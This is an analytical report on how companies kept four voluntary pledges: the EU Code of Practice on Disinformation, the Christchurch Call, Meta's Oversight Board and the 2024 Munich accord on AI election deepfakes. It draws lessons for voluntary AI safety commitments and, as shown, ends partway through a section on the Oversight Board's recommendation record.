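# What social media and election pledges suggest about voluntary AI safety commitments

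## The four pledges and why they are compared with AI safety commitments

A voluntary commitment is a public promise that no law requires a company to make and that carries no legal penalty of its own if the company breaks it. AI companies have made many, including promises to test models before release, publish frameworks for handling dangerous capabilities, and hold back systems that look too risky. This report examines what the record of similar promises by technology companies suggests will happen next.

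Four schemes make up the best-known part of that record. The EU Code of Practice on Disinformation dates from 2018, the Christchurch Call against terrorist content from 2019, and the Munich accord on AI in elections from 2024. The Oversight Board, which Facebook announced in 2018 and which opened in 2020, rules on what may stay up on Facebook and Instagram. (Facebook the company renamed itself Meta in 2021, and Twitter became X in 2023. The older names appear below where they fit the date.)

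### Self-regulation and co-regulation

Self-regulation means rules that companies set for themselves and apply without a regulator's enforcement. Co-regulation means rules that companies help to write and that a regulator then uses or enforces under a law. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2018/1808* (2018), a law on audiovisual media, defines both terms. Under self-regulation, companies and other groups adopt guidelines "amongst themselves and for themselves" and are responsible for monitoring and enforcing them. Co-regulation requires at least a legal link to the national legislator. Public authorities recognise the scheme, audit its processes and help fund it, and the state can step in if it misses its objectives.

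In the same directive, EU lawmakers wrote that a good code needs specific targets, regular and independent monitoring, and effective enforcement. They also thought that companies comply better when a law stands behind the code as a "legislative backstop". These criteria apply to codes for broadcasters and video services, so none of the four schemes had to meet them, but they are useful for examining the schemes' terms.

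All four pledges began without a regulator's backing, but the EU Code has since gained it. The companies and organisations that signed the Code rewrote it in 2022, and in February 2025 the European Commission, the EU's executive, endorsed the new version as a code of conduct under the Digital Services Act (DSA). The DSA requires very large online platforms and search engines to assess and reduce systemic risks. Fines can reach 6% of global revenue, according to Brookings' *EU Code of Practice on Disinformation* (2022). Joining a DSA code remains optional, but the think tank interface explains that large platforms that sign one face independent audits, and those that don't must prove that they meet an equivalent standard.

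### What the founders agreed to

The European Commission proposed the 2018 Code of Practice on Disinformation, and industry wrote most of it. Ten Thije (2019), in *Online platforms and the advertising industry deliver EU Code of Practice*, describes how companies turned the Commission's April 2018 policy paper and an expert group's report into measures they could take. According to the Commission's *Assessment of the Code of Practice on Disinformation* (2020), a working group of major platforms and advertising associations wrote the Code, while a "sounding board" of media, academic and civil society representatives gave advice. Facebook, Google, Twitter, Mozilla and five trade associations signed on 16 October 2018. Microsoft followed in May 2019 and TikTok in June 2020.

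Fifteen of the 21 commitments in the *EU Code of Practice on Disinformation* concern conduct. They cover advertising money that goes to spreaders of disinformation, the transparency of political advertising, fake accounts and bots, tools for users, and access for researchers. The other six concern reporting and measurement. Some of the wording is firm, but much of it is looser. Signatories promised not to prohibit or discourage good-faith research into disinformation on their platforms, but they would share data with researchers only "if relevant and possible". They also promised "reasonable efforts towards devising approaches" to disclosing "issue-based" advertising, which promotes a cause rather than a candidate. Each signatory chose which commitments applied to it. Twitter left out two, one on helping users judge doubtful news and one on giving priority to authoritative content in search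 and feeds.

The signatories agreed to each publish a yearly account of their own work and to jointly select an outside organisation to review those accounts. They also agreed to cooperate with the Commission as it assessed their reporting. If one signatory thought another was in breach, it could tell the rest, who could discuss it in a plenary meeting and eventually "invite" that signatory to withdraw. A company could also leave the whole Code, or drop a single commitment, at any time by giving notice.

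The Christchurch Call arose much more suddenly, after a gunman killed 51 worshippers at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, on 15 March 2019 and livestreamed the attack on Facebook for 17 minutes. Platforms removed millions of copies of the video in the first 24 hours (Wolbers, 2024, *The Christchurch Call to Action Loses Its Government Funding*). On 15 May, New Zealand's prime minister, Jacinda Ardern, and France's president, Emmanuel Macron, brought leaders and companies together in Paris to adopt the Call. Seventeen governments, the European Commission and eight companies joined. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Eight companies, 17 govts support Christchurch Call* lists the companies as Amazon, Dailymotion, Facebook, Google, Microsoft, Qwant, Twitter and YouTube, which is counted separately although Google owns it.

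Unlike the other three schemes, *The Christchurch Call to Action* includes promises by governments. It contains 25 commitments: five by governments, seven by companies and thirteen by both together. Governments undertook, among other things, to enforce existing laws against terrorist content and to consider further measures, including regulation. Companies undertook to take "immediate, effective measures" against the risk from livestreaming, to publish regular figures on the terrorist content they detect and remove, and to review whether their algorithms steer people towards it. The joint commitments include a shared procedure for responding after an attack and help for smaller platforms, such as shared databases of hashes (digital fingerprints that let a platform recognise a known video). The founders described the commitments as voluntary, named nobody to check compliance and set no penalty.

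The legal scholar Klonick traces the idea of the Oversight Board to years of campaigning by the press, advocacy groups and users. The Board's *From Bold Experiment to Essential Institution* cites two scandals that added to the pressure: Cambridge Analytica, in which the personal details of millions of accounts changed hands without consent, and Facebook's failure to deal with hate speech during the Rohingya genocide in Myanmar. In November 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, announced an independent body to hear appeals. According to Fox Business' *Facebook says it will create independent body to monitor offensive content*, he said the company was making too many important decisions about speech and safety alone.

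The Board makes binding rulings on single posts and recommendations on policy. Harris (2019), writing for Facebook in *Establishing Structure and Governance for an Independent Oversight Board*, said the company would carry out the rulings promptly. That promise applies even when Facebook's leadership disagrees, unless local law forbids compliance, according to Axios' *Facebook unveils charter for its global content oversight board* (2019). Facebook may decline the recommendations but must respond to them, and the deadline was originally 30 days.

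Facebook paid for all this, so the founders had to find a way of keeping the money from becoming a lever. They set up a trust under Delaware law to hold the budget, pay the staff and formally appoint members. Harris (2019), in *An Update on Building a Global Oversight Board*, put Facebook's initial contribution at $130 million, enough for about six years. Meta cannot take back money it has already committed because it dislikes a ruling. It did have a hand in who sat on the Board at the start: Facebook chose a small first group, who then helped to choose others, with the Board taking the lead on later appointments. Twenty members were in place when the Board opened to appeals on 22 October 2020. At that point users could challenge only the removal of a post, not a decision to leave one up. On 1 December the Board announced its first six cases, from more than 20,000 submissions. (The Board's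 own history dates the first selection to October, the month in which appeals opened.)

The Munich accord is the only one of the four that concerns AI directly. Twenty companies signed it at the Munich Security Conference on 16 February 2024, in a year when more than 40 countries were due to vote. They included Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, TikTok, X, OpenAI and Anthropic. Midjourney, a popular image generator, was not among them. The Munich Security Conference later listed 27 signatories. *Tech giants sign voluntary accord to combat election deepfakes generated with AI* (O'Brien and Swenson, 2024) describes two recent fakes that had caused alarm. Someone had used robocalls imitating President Biden's voice to try to discourage people from voting in the New Hampshire primary. In Slovakia, days before an election, audio clips circulated in which a liberal candidate appeared to discuss rigging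 the vote and raising the price of beer.

The Munich Security Conference's *A Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections* (2024) targets "deceptive AI election content". It defines this as convincing AI-made audio, video or images that either fake the appearance, voice or actions of candidates, election officials and other key figures, or give voters false information about when, where or how to vote. Its eight commitments ran "through 2024". Companies would assess their models for this risk, work towards labelling AI-made material in machine-readable form, share tools and good practice, tell the public about their policies, and support public education. They would also be "seeking to detect" such content on their own platforms and "seeking to appropriately address" it.

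O'Brien and Swenson point out that the companies did not promise to ban or remove deepfakes. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, told them that the accord was not meant as "a straitjacket on everybody". The accord left out models intended for research or mainly for business customers. It did not name an outside party to check compliance or set any consequence for a company that did nothing.

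| Scheme | What prompted it | Who joined | What they promised | Who checks | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice on Disinformation (October 2018) | The Commission's April 2018 policy paper on disinformation | Four technology companies and five trade associations; Microsoft and TikTok later | 21 commitments on advertising, fake accounts, user tools, research access and reporting | Signatories report on themselves; a reviewer of their choice and the Commission assess the reports | Other signatories may invite the offender to withdraw |
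| Christchurch Call (May 2019) | The livestreamed murder of 51 people at two mosques | 17 governments, the European Commission and eight companies | 25 commitments against terrorist and violent extremist content | Nobody named | Nothing specified |
| Oversight Board (announced 2018, opened October 2020) | Years of criticism of Facebook's handling of content and data | Facebook alone | To obey rulings on single posts and to answer policy advice | The Board, through its cases and its tracking of recommendations | No penalty in Facebook's founding announcements |
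| Munich accord (February 2024) | Election deepfakes and a crowded election year | 20 companies, later 27 | Eight commitments on deceptive AI election content, through 2024 | Nobody named | Nothing specified |

The Oversight Board fits poorly in this table because the other three entries are joint pledges. In each of those, a group of companies agreed on a text, and the natural test is whether each company did what it had signed. The Board is one company's standing institution, with staff, a budget and a stream of cases. Its record can show whether a company will obey an outside body that it created and paid for, but it is much weaker evidence of whether rivals keep a promise they made together.

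### Why the comparison is a natural one

The pledges and AI safety commitments involve several of the same companies. Google, Microsoft and Meta, which all develop AI models, joined all three joint pledges. Amazon joined the Call and the accord. OpenAI and Anthropic were not among the founding members of the Code or the Call, but both signed the accord. The accord is itself a small AI safety commitment, because it includes a promise to assess models for one kind of risk.

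The circumstances also look similar. Companies made these promises under public pressure, often just after something had gone visibly wrong, and usually before legislators had acted. The EU did not yet have the Digital Services Act in 2018. O'Brien and Swenson noted that when the Munich accord appeared, the US Congress had yet to pass any law on AI in politics, which left the companies "to largely govern themselves". Christchurch fits this pattern less well because, as Wolbers observes, governments have banned terrorist content since the early days of the internet; they struggled to enforce national rules across borders and to deal with material that is vile but lawful.

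These similarities make the comparison reasonable, but it is still an inference, because the founders did not design the schemes as a test of AI safety promises. When Clegg said in 2019 that he hoped the Oversight Board would become "a model for our industry", he meant social media.

People who have studied the schemes draw different lessons from them. The Brennan Center (2024), a US law and policy institute, called the Munich pledges "entirely unenforceable". The advocacy group Public Citizen welcomed them but said self-policing was not enough. Wolbers, who used to work for the Oversight Board, puts more trust in governments, companies and civil society working together. The Board offers its own independent oversight as a framework for other platforms, and interface sees codes of conduct as a bridge between self-regulation and binding law.

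## The case that pledges fail without law: the EU Code and the Munich accord

A company gets good publicity the day it signs a public pledge, but the work comes later. If the pledge has no definition of success, no outside checks, and no consequences for doing little, the company has had most of the benefit before it starts. According to the Brennan Center's *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025), many signatories of the Munich accord could "claim the public goodwill" of joining "without having to account for their follow-through".

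EU DisinfoLab (2026), a non-profit that studies disinformation, complains that nobody can make a company keep its commitments under the EU Code and that the Code never defined success or failure. Companies report how many posts they labelled and how many accounts they banned, but those figures measure activity rather than effectiveness. Stopping ten harmful incidents, for example, is a poor result if a hundred were coming. EU DisinfoLab also doubts that any voluntary scheme can fix problems that come from the way platforms make money.

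The European Fact-Checking Standards Network (EFCSN), which represents independent fact-checkers, is less critical of the text. Its *The Moment of Truth for the Code of Conduct on Disinformation* (2025) calls the Code "still fit for purpose" and blames companies that ignored it. EFCSN's members have a stake here, since the Code commits platforms to pay fact-checkers fairly. If EFCSN is right, enforcing the existing text might be enough, but on EU DisinfoLab's view someone would also have to work out what the text is supposed to achieve.

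### What companies reported under the Code

Early reviewers of the 2018 Code, including the Commission, found it vague. It had no measurable objectives, and nobody independent verified what platforms claimed. The 2022 rewrite fixed much of this on paper. It has 44 commitments, divided into 128 measures, most with a list of what a company must report. Under one commitment, for example, platforms would help set up an independent body to vet researchers who want sensitive data, and would have to disclose how much they paid towards it and how many research projects got access. Large platforms fill in a common template every six months.

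This made the Code specific enough to grade. In *But did they really?*, Mündges and Park (2024) assessed the first set of reports, 859 pages that Google, Meta, Microsoft, TikTok and Twitter published in early 2023. Two coders independently marked each answer as poor (1), adequate (2) or good (3), and the lead authors settled disagreements. An adequate answer showed some effort but had notable gaps.

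Google scored 2.1, Meta and TikTok 2.0, and Microsoft 1.9, which gives an average of 2.0 without Twitter. These four companies gave incomplete answers for 49% of the measures that called for a written answer. For 58% of the measures that called for figures, at least some were missing or unsuitable. When asked how it helped users think critically about what they read, Instagram described a campaign about privacy settings and screen time. The companies did worst on support for researchers (1.6) and best on political advertising (2.2), although three of the five had opted out of most of the political advertising measures.

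Twitter scored 1.0, the lowest possible mark, and all its answers were deficient. It left many sections blank and filled others with text that appeared to come from its own website. In May 2023, under its new owner, Elon Musk, it left the Code. The only immediate response from Brussels was a warning. EU commissioner Thierry Breton said that fighting disinformation would become a legal obligation under the DSA after 25 August, according to eucrim's *Signatories and Commission Assess Strengthened Code of Practice on Disinformation*.

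Mündges and Park graded whether companies answered the questions, but did not check whether the answers were true. Some answers look doubtful. TikTok put fake accounts at 0.0067% of its monthly users, while Meta estimated around 5% for its own platforms. The reports they graded were also the first on a long new template, so some improvement was likely in later ones.

Companies received few high ratings a year later. In *Implementing the EU Code of Practice on Disinformation*, Botan and Meyer (2025) assessed reports covering January to June 2024 for the European Digital Media Observatory (EDMO), an EU-funded network of researchers and fact-checkers. They looked at eight commitments on users, researchers and fact-checkers, and checked companies' claims against outside sources where they could. They gave four companies a total of 32 ratings: four high, 16 partial and 12 low. Microsoft was rated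 low on all eight commitments, though Botan and Meyer say readers should take its services' lower-risk profile into account. Mündges and Park used a different scale and selection, so the two sets of ratings can't show a precise trend.

Botan and Meyer also surveyed 91 experts in 25 countries, and the results suggest that a company can report well and cooperate badly, or the reverse. This is a problem for anyone who relies on company reports, including critics. TikTok's reporting was the best of the four companies, with no low ratings, but experts called its support for fact-checkers "very poor". Meta's reporting on its work with researchers was partial or low, but experts called that work "excellent". However, few people had dealt with some of the platforms, and *Accountability in name only*, a peer-reviewed article on fact-checkers in 21 EU countries, draws its survey findings about TikTok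 from just four agreements.

The Code did include a plan to measure whether any of this reduced disinformation. Signatories were to produce "structural indicators", such as how much disinformation users can find on each platform, within nine months of signing. Mündges and Park report that the working group missed the deadline and had no workable proposal. In February 2025 the Commission and the European Board for Digital Services, which brings together national regulators, were still asking signatories to put the indicators into practice, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *Commission and EBDS endorse the integration of the Code of Practice*. Companies filed thousands of answers over several years without an agreed way to tell whether the Code worked, which is probably the best evidence for EU DisinfoLab's complaint.

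### What happened when the Code gained legal force

Supporters of voluntary codes can accept all of this and still defend them as preparation for law. On this view, a few years of imperfect reporting help a regulator learn what to ask for. The European Commission goes further and calls the Code an effective tool for limiting disinformation during elections, the pandemic and the war in Ukraine.

The preparation argument has some merit. Democracy Reporting International, a Berlin-based group that signed the Code, points out in *Big tech is backing out of commitments countering disinformation* that reports under the Code were the only source of figures on how many researchers asked platforms for public data under the DSA and how many got it. WhatsApp and Messenger also accepted measures against misinformation, although the DSA in principle did not cover them.

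The Code took effect as a code of conduct under the DSA on 1 July 2025, which made the commitments that large platforms had accepted subject to yearly audits. Regulators may also count full adherence as a suitable way of reducing risk, according to the European Commission's *Commission endorses the integration of the voluntary Code of Practice on Disinformation* (2025).

Before the change took effect, companies could revise the list of measures they accepted. Democracy Reporting International compared the 2022 lists with the new ones, which the Commission published in January 2025. It counted 132 possible measures, including four commitments that have no sub-measures. The average service accepted 76.8 of them in 2022 and 52.8 in 2025, a cut of 31%.

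| Service | Measures accepted in 2022 | Measures accepted in 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Advertising | 49 | 21 | −57% |
| Bing Search | 75 | 33 | −56% |
| LinkedIn | 99 | 47 | −53% |
| Google Advertising | 69 | 42 | −39% |
| TikTok | 114 | 72 | −37% |
| YouTube | 77 | 58 | −25% |
| Google Search | 70 | 55 | −21% |
| Instagram | 113 | 96 | −15% |
| Facebook | 112 | 96 | −14% |
| WhatsApp | 33 | 30 | −9% |
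| Messenger | 34 | 31 | −9% |

The headline figure understates the retreat because many of the surviving measures concern the running of the Code (its website, task force and reporting). Excluding those, the average fell from 44.5 to 24.8, a cut of 44%. Support for fact-checkers shrank most, by 64%. Every platform dropped the commitment to help create an independent body for vetting researchers.

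Google, Microsoft and TikTok said that measures on political advertising no longer applied because they don't allow political ads. This is partly fair, but Democracy Reporting International replies that a ban also needs enforcing, and that political actors got around TikTok's during the Romanian elections. Google said that the fact-checking measures were not "relevant, pertinent, nor practicable" for Search and YouTube. LinkedIn said that the fact-checking measures were out of proportion to its risks, although its own risk assessment had rated election misinformation "high". LinkedIn also gave up commitments on media literacy and safe design, saying that their vague terms created "auditing challenges".

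Meta kept nearly all its fact-checking measures but said it would keep reviewing whether they should apply. TikTok kept some of its own on condition that rivals offering similar services did the same. TikTok's condition suggests that when a safeguard in a joint pledge costs money and competitors can drop it, each company has a reason to wait and see what the others do, and one departure can lead to more.

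The prospect of audits may explain part of the 31%. EFCSN concludes roughly that YouTube was happy to make promises until someone proposed to check them. It says YouTube never took any real steps towards its fact-checking commitments and could now avoid an audit of them. LinkedIn's mention of auditing also suggests that audits mattered. But two other things changed in January 2025. Mark Zuckerberg announced that Meta would end its fact-checking programme in the United States, and a new US administration, widely expected to oppose European rules, took office. Nobody can say how much of the 31% each of the three explains.

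Some of the abandoned promises had substance. Google Search used to show fact-checks beside results when people searched for a debunked claim. By Google's own count, these appeared more than 120 million times every six months in the EU. Google announced in June 2025 that it would end the feature, and EFCSN says it did so without telling the Code's task force. The Code had therefore coincided with a useful and widely seen feature, but Google could end it on its own.

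### Enforcement since 2025

By early 2026 YouTube, Google Search, Bing and LinkedIn had left the fact-checking part of the Code. EFCSN's *The Great Retreat* (2026) warns that such departures could empty the Code just as it gains legal weight, and asks the Commission to investigate whether they breach the DSA. The Code is still operating. In March 2026 the large platforms published their first reports under its new status, as the European Commission's *Code of Conduct on Disinformation* (2026) records, and in October QuotaClimat, a French group that monitors climate information, joined at the Commission's invitation.

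Meta's fact-checking comes closest to a comparison between a place with a law and a place without one. Meta has kept professional fact-checking in Europe while dismantling it in the United States, and EFCSN regards the European programme as a model for the industry. *Accountability in name only* argues that the DSA seems to be the only thing preventing Meta from dismantling it in Europe too. That may well be right about Meta, but Google and Microsoft gave up their fact-checking commitments under the same law. A legal benchmark that companies can decline is evidently not enough to keep all of them committed.

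X had left the Code but was still bound by the DSA. In December 2025 the Commission fined it €120 million, the first penalty under the law's rules for online content. One breach concerned the blue checkmarks that X sold, which regulators considered deceptive. The others concerned errors in its public database of advertisements and obstacles to researchers seeking data, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act*. The Commission did not rule on disinformation itself, but Twitter had once voluntarily promised both openness about advertising and access for researchers.

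The European Commission's *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026) describes the changes X must make after the fine. X must make its advertising database faster and easier to search, give eligible researchers free access to public data, and stop using its terms of service to forbid them from collecting such data automatically. An outside auditor will check the changes, and X must carry out any recommendations in full. The Commission accepted the plan in July 2026 and gave X six months. The Board for Digital Services had judged the plan insufficient, mainly because of weak audit arrangements, and the Commission responded by clarifying several points.

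X has asked the EU's General Court to annul the case. ABC News' *EU vows to defend its stand against X* (2026) reports that the US Justice Department applied in September to support X, accusing the Commission of "regulatory overreach". Two and a half years passed between Twitter's exit from the Code and the first fine, and a year after that the dispute was still in court.

Legally required reporting has some of the same weaknesses as voluntary reporting. X is under investigation because its AI chatbot, Grok, let people make sexualised images of real people, including children. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, puts the number of child abuse images at 23,000 or more and asks whether Europe needs new AI rules or just needs to enforce its existing ones. Scott and Jahangir (2026), in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk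 Reports*, report that X's 2026 risk assessment treated such images mostly as a danger from AI content made elsewhere.

Audits have limits too. DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025) notes that platforms defined some of the benchmarks themselves in the first round, which 19 providers published in late 2024. In a case Scott and Jahangir describe, Pornhub's auditor failed the company on protecting minors for the second year running, and Pornhub again refused to check ages across its site. Auditors can only report their findings, so changing a company's behaviour takes a regulator willing to act on them.

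The Commission does seem increasingly willing to enforce the Digital Services Act. On 3 December 2026 it provisionally found that Meta had failed to protect users from scam advertisements, some of them with AI-made images of public figures. Meta can still contest the finding. If the Commission confirms it, it can fine Meta, a power it never had over signatories of the 2018 Code. But the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) says that the risk from these advertisements had stayed largely unchanged through Meta's first four mandatory annual risk assessments.

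### How companies reported on the Munich accord

The Munich accord had none of these mechanisms, so the Brennan Center had to rely on what companies chose to disclose. The companies had three opportunities to report their progress. US Senator Mark Warner wrote to signatories in May 2024 to ask what they had done, the accord's website published progress updates in September, and the Center sent its own request to all 27 signatories in December.

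Warner got the most responses, with 85% of companies giving him some information. Fewer than half submitted an update for the website, and 12 of the 27 answered the Center. Across all three sets of responses, companies addressed an average of 66.4% of the eight commitments. Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, TikTok, LG AI Research and ElevenLabs, which makes synthetic voices, responded all three times.

The Center then rated each company on each commitment as met, partly met, or "not met or no information provided". The Brennan Center's appendix, *How Tech Companies Performed on Their Promises to Protect Elections from AI* (2025), explains that the raters accepted companies' claims without checking them against other evidence. They did want specifics, though. Google got full marks for public education when it listed its election information panels and a €25 million investment, but only partial marks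 for a vaguer statement on the same subject. X told Warner that its safety teams "remain alert" to manipulation but didn't say what they were doing about it.

Under this method, a company that exaggerated its work would score well, while one that worked hard but didn't report it would score as if it had done nothing. Companies that submitted no report received 65.5% of the lowest ratings. The figures are therefore weak evidence of how many deepfakes companies caught or labelled. They are better evidence that many signatories didn't keep their promise to be open with the public about their work.

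The Brennan Center accepts that there is no direct evidence that AI-made disinformation changed the outcome of a major election in 2024. Defenders of the accord might cite this in its favor, but this alone doesn't show that the accord helped. To judge that, one would need some idea of how many serious deepfakes would have circulated without it, and nobody has that figure. EU DisinfoLab's example of the ten incidents and the hundred illustrates the same problem.

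There are other plausible explanations for the quiet year. Companies may have taken the same precautions anyway, or propagandists may have found older methods cheaper and good enough. Midjourney never signed, so the accord cannot explain any restraint it showed. It is also very hard to tell whether a fake recording changed votes, so a lack of proof is weak evidence that none did. The same caution applies to the accord's critics. The Biden robocalls came before the companies signed, and a few later fakes would not show that the accord had failed, since it might have prevented others.

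The Brennan Center thinks Congress and the states should require companies to report and should penalise those that break the rules. It also suggests how to write a better voluntary accord. The accord would set out in advance what companies must report and have them pay into a common fund for independent audits, with outside experts supervising the auditors. The signatories of the Munich accord promised to act only through 2024, so its commitments had expired almost two years before the US midterm elections of November 2026.

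## The case for cooperation and independent oversight: the Christchurch Call and Meta's Oversight Board

Defenders of voluntary schemes, few of whom think companies can manage without law, argue that law comes late and stops at national borders, and that companies, governments and outside experts can do useful work together in the meantime. Jacinda Ardern made this case in *There’s a model for governing AI. Here it is*, published in June 2023, five months after she stepped down as New Zealand's prime minister. She offered the Christchurch Call as a model because it had already brought governments, rival companies and civil society together. In a passage quoted in NZEDGE's *Jacinda Ardern Says There’s a Model to Govern AI*, she wrote that AI was "evolving too quickly for any single regulatory fix" and that governments could not do the job alone.

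Yoshino and Lemos (2026), in *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board*, want AI companies to accept independent oversight bodies. They were answering Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had asked a month earlier whether AI companies would learn social media's lessons before or after a disaster. They agree with Amodei that legislation is essential but slow. They argue that by the time legislators have dealt with one generation of technology, companies have moved on to the next.

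All three advocates have a stake in these institutions. Ardern co-founded the Call and is now patron of the Christchurch Call Foundation, according to the Council on Foundations' *Right Honourable Dame Jacinda Ardern*. Kenji Yoshino and Ronaldo Lemos sit on the Oversight Board, which has been looking for a role in AI. The three also know the institutions from the inside and have made some of the frankest criticisms of both.

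### What the Christchurch Call changed

The Call's best-known product is its crisis protocol. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, compared it to having doctors on call at a hospital, telling GZERO Media that contacts in companies and governments all get an alert at once when a shooting happens. Ardern credits the protocol with the response to a 2022 mass shooting at a supermarket in Buffalo, New York. The Christchurch gunman had broadcast for 17 minutes, but companies stopped the Buffalo livestream within two and quickly removed footage from many platforms.

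The protocol probably deserves more credit for the removal of copies than for the two minutes it took to stop the live broadcast. Only the platform hosting a broadcast can cut it off, but a shared alert helps other platforms look for copies. Members also used the protocol during a terrorist attack in New Lynn, a suburb of Auckland. They used it again during the occupation of New Zealand's parliament grounds, when an alternative media outlet tried to share a conspiracy video about the mosque attacks.

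The Call also changed an existing industry group. Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube had set up the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT) in 2017 to share knowledge and technology. In September 2019, four months after the Call began, they made it a separate organisation that could work with governments and civil society, according to ORF, an Indian think tank. GIFCT runs a shared database of hashes, which contained about 390,000 distinct items according to GIFCT (2024). It also mentors smaller firms, and DPMC (2023), the department that serves New Zealand's prime minister, told ministers that this programme had helped to raise performance across the sector.

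Howell (2024), in *Online Violent Content After Five Years of the Christchurch Call*, thinks it highly likely that companies would have developed the tools the Call promoted even without it. Google built one of them, which helps small platforms protect their users. A firm that did not appear among the Call's members or partners launched another, a portal on transparency schemes. Howell also points to a video of a protester's self-immolation outside the Israeli embassy in Washington, which was still easy to find online. That example is weaker, because it isn't obvious that the video counts as terrorist or violent extremist content.

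Howell's objection is stronger against the tools than against the protocol. A company has its own reasons to build detection software, but an alert system that covers competitors and governments needs someone to bring them together. However, the four companies had founded GIFCT two years before Ardern and Emmanuel Macron launched the Call. The Call seems to have widened and sped up cooperation that had already begun, though it is hard to say by how much.

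The protocol also depends on companies keeping enough staff to use it. Ardern herself said in November 2023 that companies had often failed to deploy the protocols properly after Hamas attacked Israel that October, and that some firms were moderating less because of budget and job cuts. Axios' *New Zealand's Ardern drafts AI in the fight against extremist content*, which carried the interview, noted that members had virtually no reporting requirements. A company could cut its moderation team and still take credit for joining. The Call's latest progress report covered only two companies, Google and Microsoft.

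Ardern was speaking at a summit in Paris where OpenAI and Anthropic joined the Call, along with Discord and Vimeo. Meta and Google sent nobody. *Dame Jacinda Ardern's Christchurch Call grows* (Witton, 2023) reports that Macron told the BBC this showed "they don't want to play anymore". Missing one meeting doesn't prove that a company has abandoned its commitments, and Google had contributed to the progress report. But both companies' services had carried the gunman's video in 2019, and YouTube had counted one upload of it per second.

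### The withheld evaluations

The Call's founders named nobody to check compliance, but late in 2019 New Zealand agreed to create an advisory network of civil society groups. The network grew to more than 50 organisations and individuals, who worked as volunteers. In 2022 they began the first independent evaluation, using surveys and their own research to assess whether the Call's members were keeping their promises.

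According to the Internet Governance Project, a Georgia Tech group that belonged to the network, senior people in governments and companies objected when the network sent its finished reports to governments. Most of them had not been involved in the evaluation. The network then came under strong pressure not to publish. Its members heard that some countries would refuse to deal with them in future and that relations with others would become "more strained". A majority voted not to publish the reports. The Internet Governance Project resigned on 9 November 2023, the day before the Paris summit, saying that the process offered only the appearance of accountability.

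Hanne, in *Full of Sound and Fury*, adds that the evaluators had faulted India in particular. Hanne wrote it for the Free Speech Union, a New Zealand campaign group hostile to the Call, and relied on a radio interview with the project's founder, Milton Mueller.

However, the Christchurch Call Advisory Network did produce an evaluation. Its *Christchurch Call evaluation report November 2023* (2023) is a 20-page account of a pilot covering a "selective sample" of governments and companies. The Internet Governance Project wrote of several "reports" on states' compliance, while the surviving document is a single report with a broader subject. This difference suggests that the network most likely withheld its assessments of individual signatories and released a general report on how the Call had influenced them, though it may instead have changed its mind after the vote.

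Either way, the episode complicates the case for cooperation. Governments were among those that objected, so their participation did not make the scheme more open to scrutiny. The evaluators also had no guaranteed right to publish. They depended on the goodwill of the people they were evaluating, and some evaluators valued access to those people more than the reports.

### The Call as a non-profit

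On 1 July 2024 New Zealand stopped funding the Call, which became a non-profit supported by charities and by companies including Meta and Microsoft. Wolbers welcomed the change because, in her view, it stops governments or the United Nations from dominating the Call. She compares the Call to ICANN and the Internet Engineering Task Force, which help run the internet and also started as small government projects. She also thinks companies take a scheme more seriously when they pay for it, which would help separate serious members from those looking for publicity.

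A company that funds the Call may instead expect gentler treatment from it, and Wolbers concedes that the sums are tiny for Meta or Microsoft. The Oversight Board's founders at least put its money in a trust separate from Meta. Wolbers also warns that the Call would "fade from existence" unless its new managers recruited more members and held them to their commitments.

The Christchurch Call has not faded yet. Ardern spoke for it at the 2025 Paris Peace Forum alongside Microsoft's Lisa Monaco, in the GZERO Media interview *Jacinda Ardern and Lisa Monaco on cybersecurity, AI, and protecting democracy*. The Call has more than 130 members, and Ardern told Mediaweek that the world now has "a civil defence-style model" for livestreamed attacks. That fairly describes the Call's strongest achievement, but emergency response covers only part of its 25 commitments.

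### How the Oversight Board binds Meta

The Oversight Board has its own budget and an agreed right to publish, both of which the Call's evaluators lacked. Users who disagree with Meta's decision on a post can appeal to the Board, and Meta can also refer difficult cases. The Board picks a few cases, invites public comments, and publishes its rulings with reasons. Meta then carries out the rulings.

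Members of Meta's Oversight Board reach a ruling in two steps, according to *Is Meta's Oversight Board a Model for AI Governance?* (Frazier, Klonick and Yoshino, 2026). They first ask whether the post breaks Meta's own rules, which Yoshino compares to statutes. They then ask whether the rule itself is acceptable under international human rights law. A rule can fail, for example, if users had no fair notice of it or if it restricts more speech than it needs to.

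Only its own promise binds Meta to obey the Board's rulings, but Yoshino says it always has. His best example is a 2023 case about a video of a speech in which Hun Sen, then prime minister of Cambodia, threatened his opponents. Meta had left the video up, and the Board ordered it to take the video down. Yoshino feared Hun Sen would shut off the internet or expel Facebook from the country, but Meta complied. This case is much better evidence that Meta keeps its promise than the many in which it had made a mistake and had no reason to resist.

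Yoshino thinks the recommendations have mattered more than the rulings. In one case, Meta had left up a post that urged transgender people, in coded language, to kill themselves. Removing the post corrected only that error, but asking whether moderators were trained to recognise coded abuse might prevent others. Meta also began labelling manipulated media after the Board took up a case about an altered video of President Biden.

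The Board has tried to measure some of these effects. After Meta stopped treating an Iranian protest slogan as a threat, Instagram posts containing it rose by 29% across the same accounts, pages and groups. After Meta relaxed its rule on the Arabic word "shaheed", often translated as "martyr", the daily number of widely viewed posts using it rose by 19.5%. Another recommendation led Meta to offer people a short lesson instead of a penalty for a first minor offence, and nearly three million users started the lesson in three months. These are the Board's own figures, but they describe changes in what people could post, which is more than the EU Code's signatories agreed to measure.

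Klonick, who followed the Board's creation from inside Facebook, says some senior staff who had tried to stop it now value it. The Board works through hard questions that they would otherwise have to settle alone.

### What the 75% leaves out

The Board has issued more than 200 decisions and more than 300 recommendations. By its own count, Meta has adopted about 75% of the recommendations fully or partly, up from the 71% that Wolbers cited in 2024. Meta had responded to 326 recommendations by the end of 2025, according to Turner's *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (2026).

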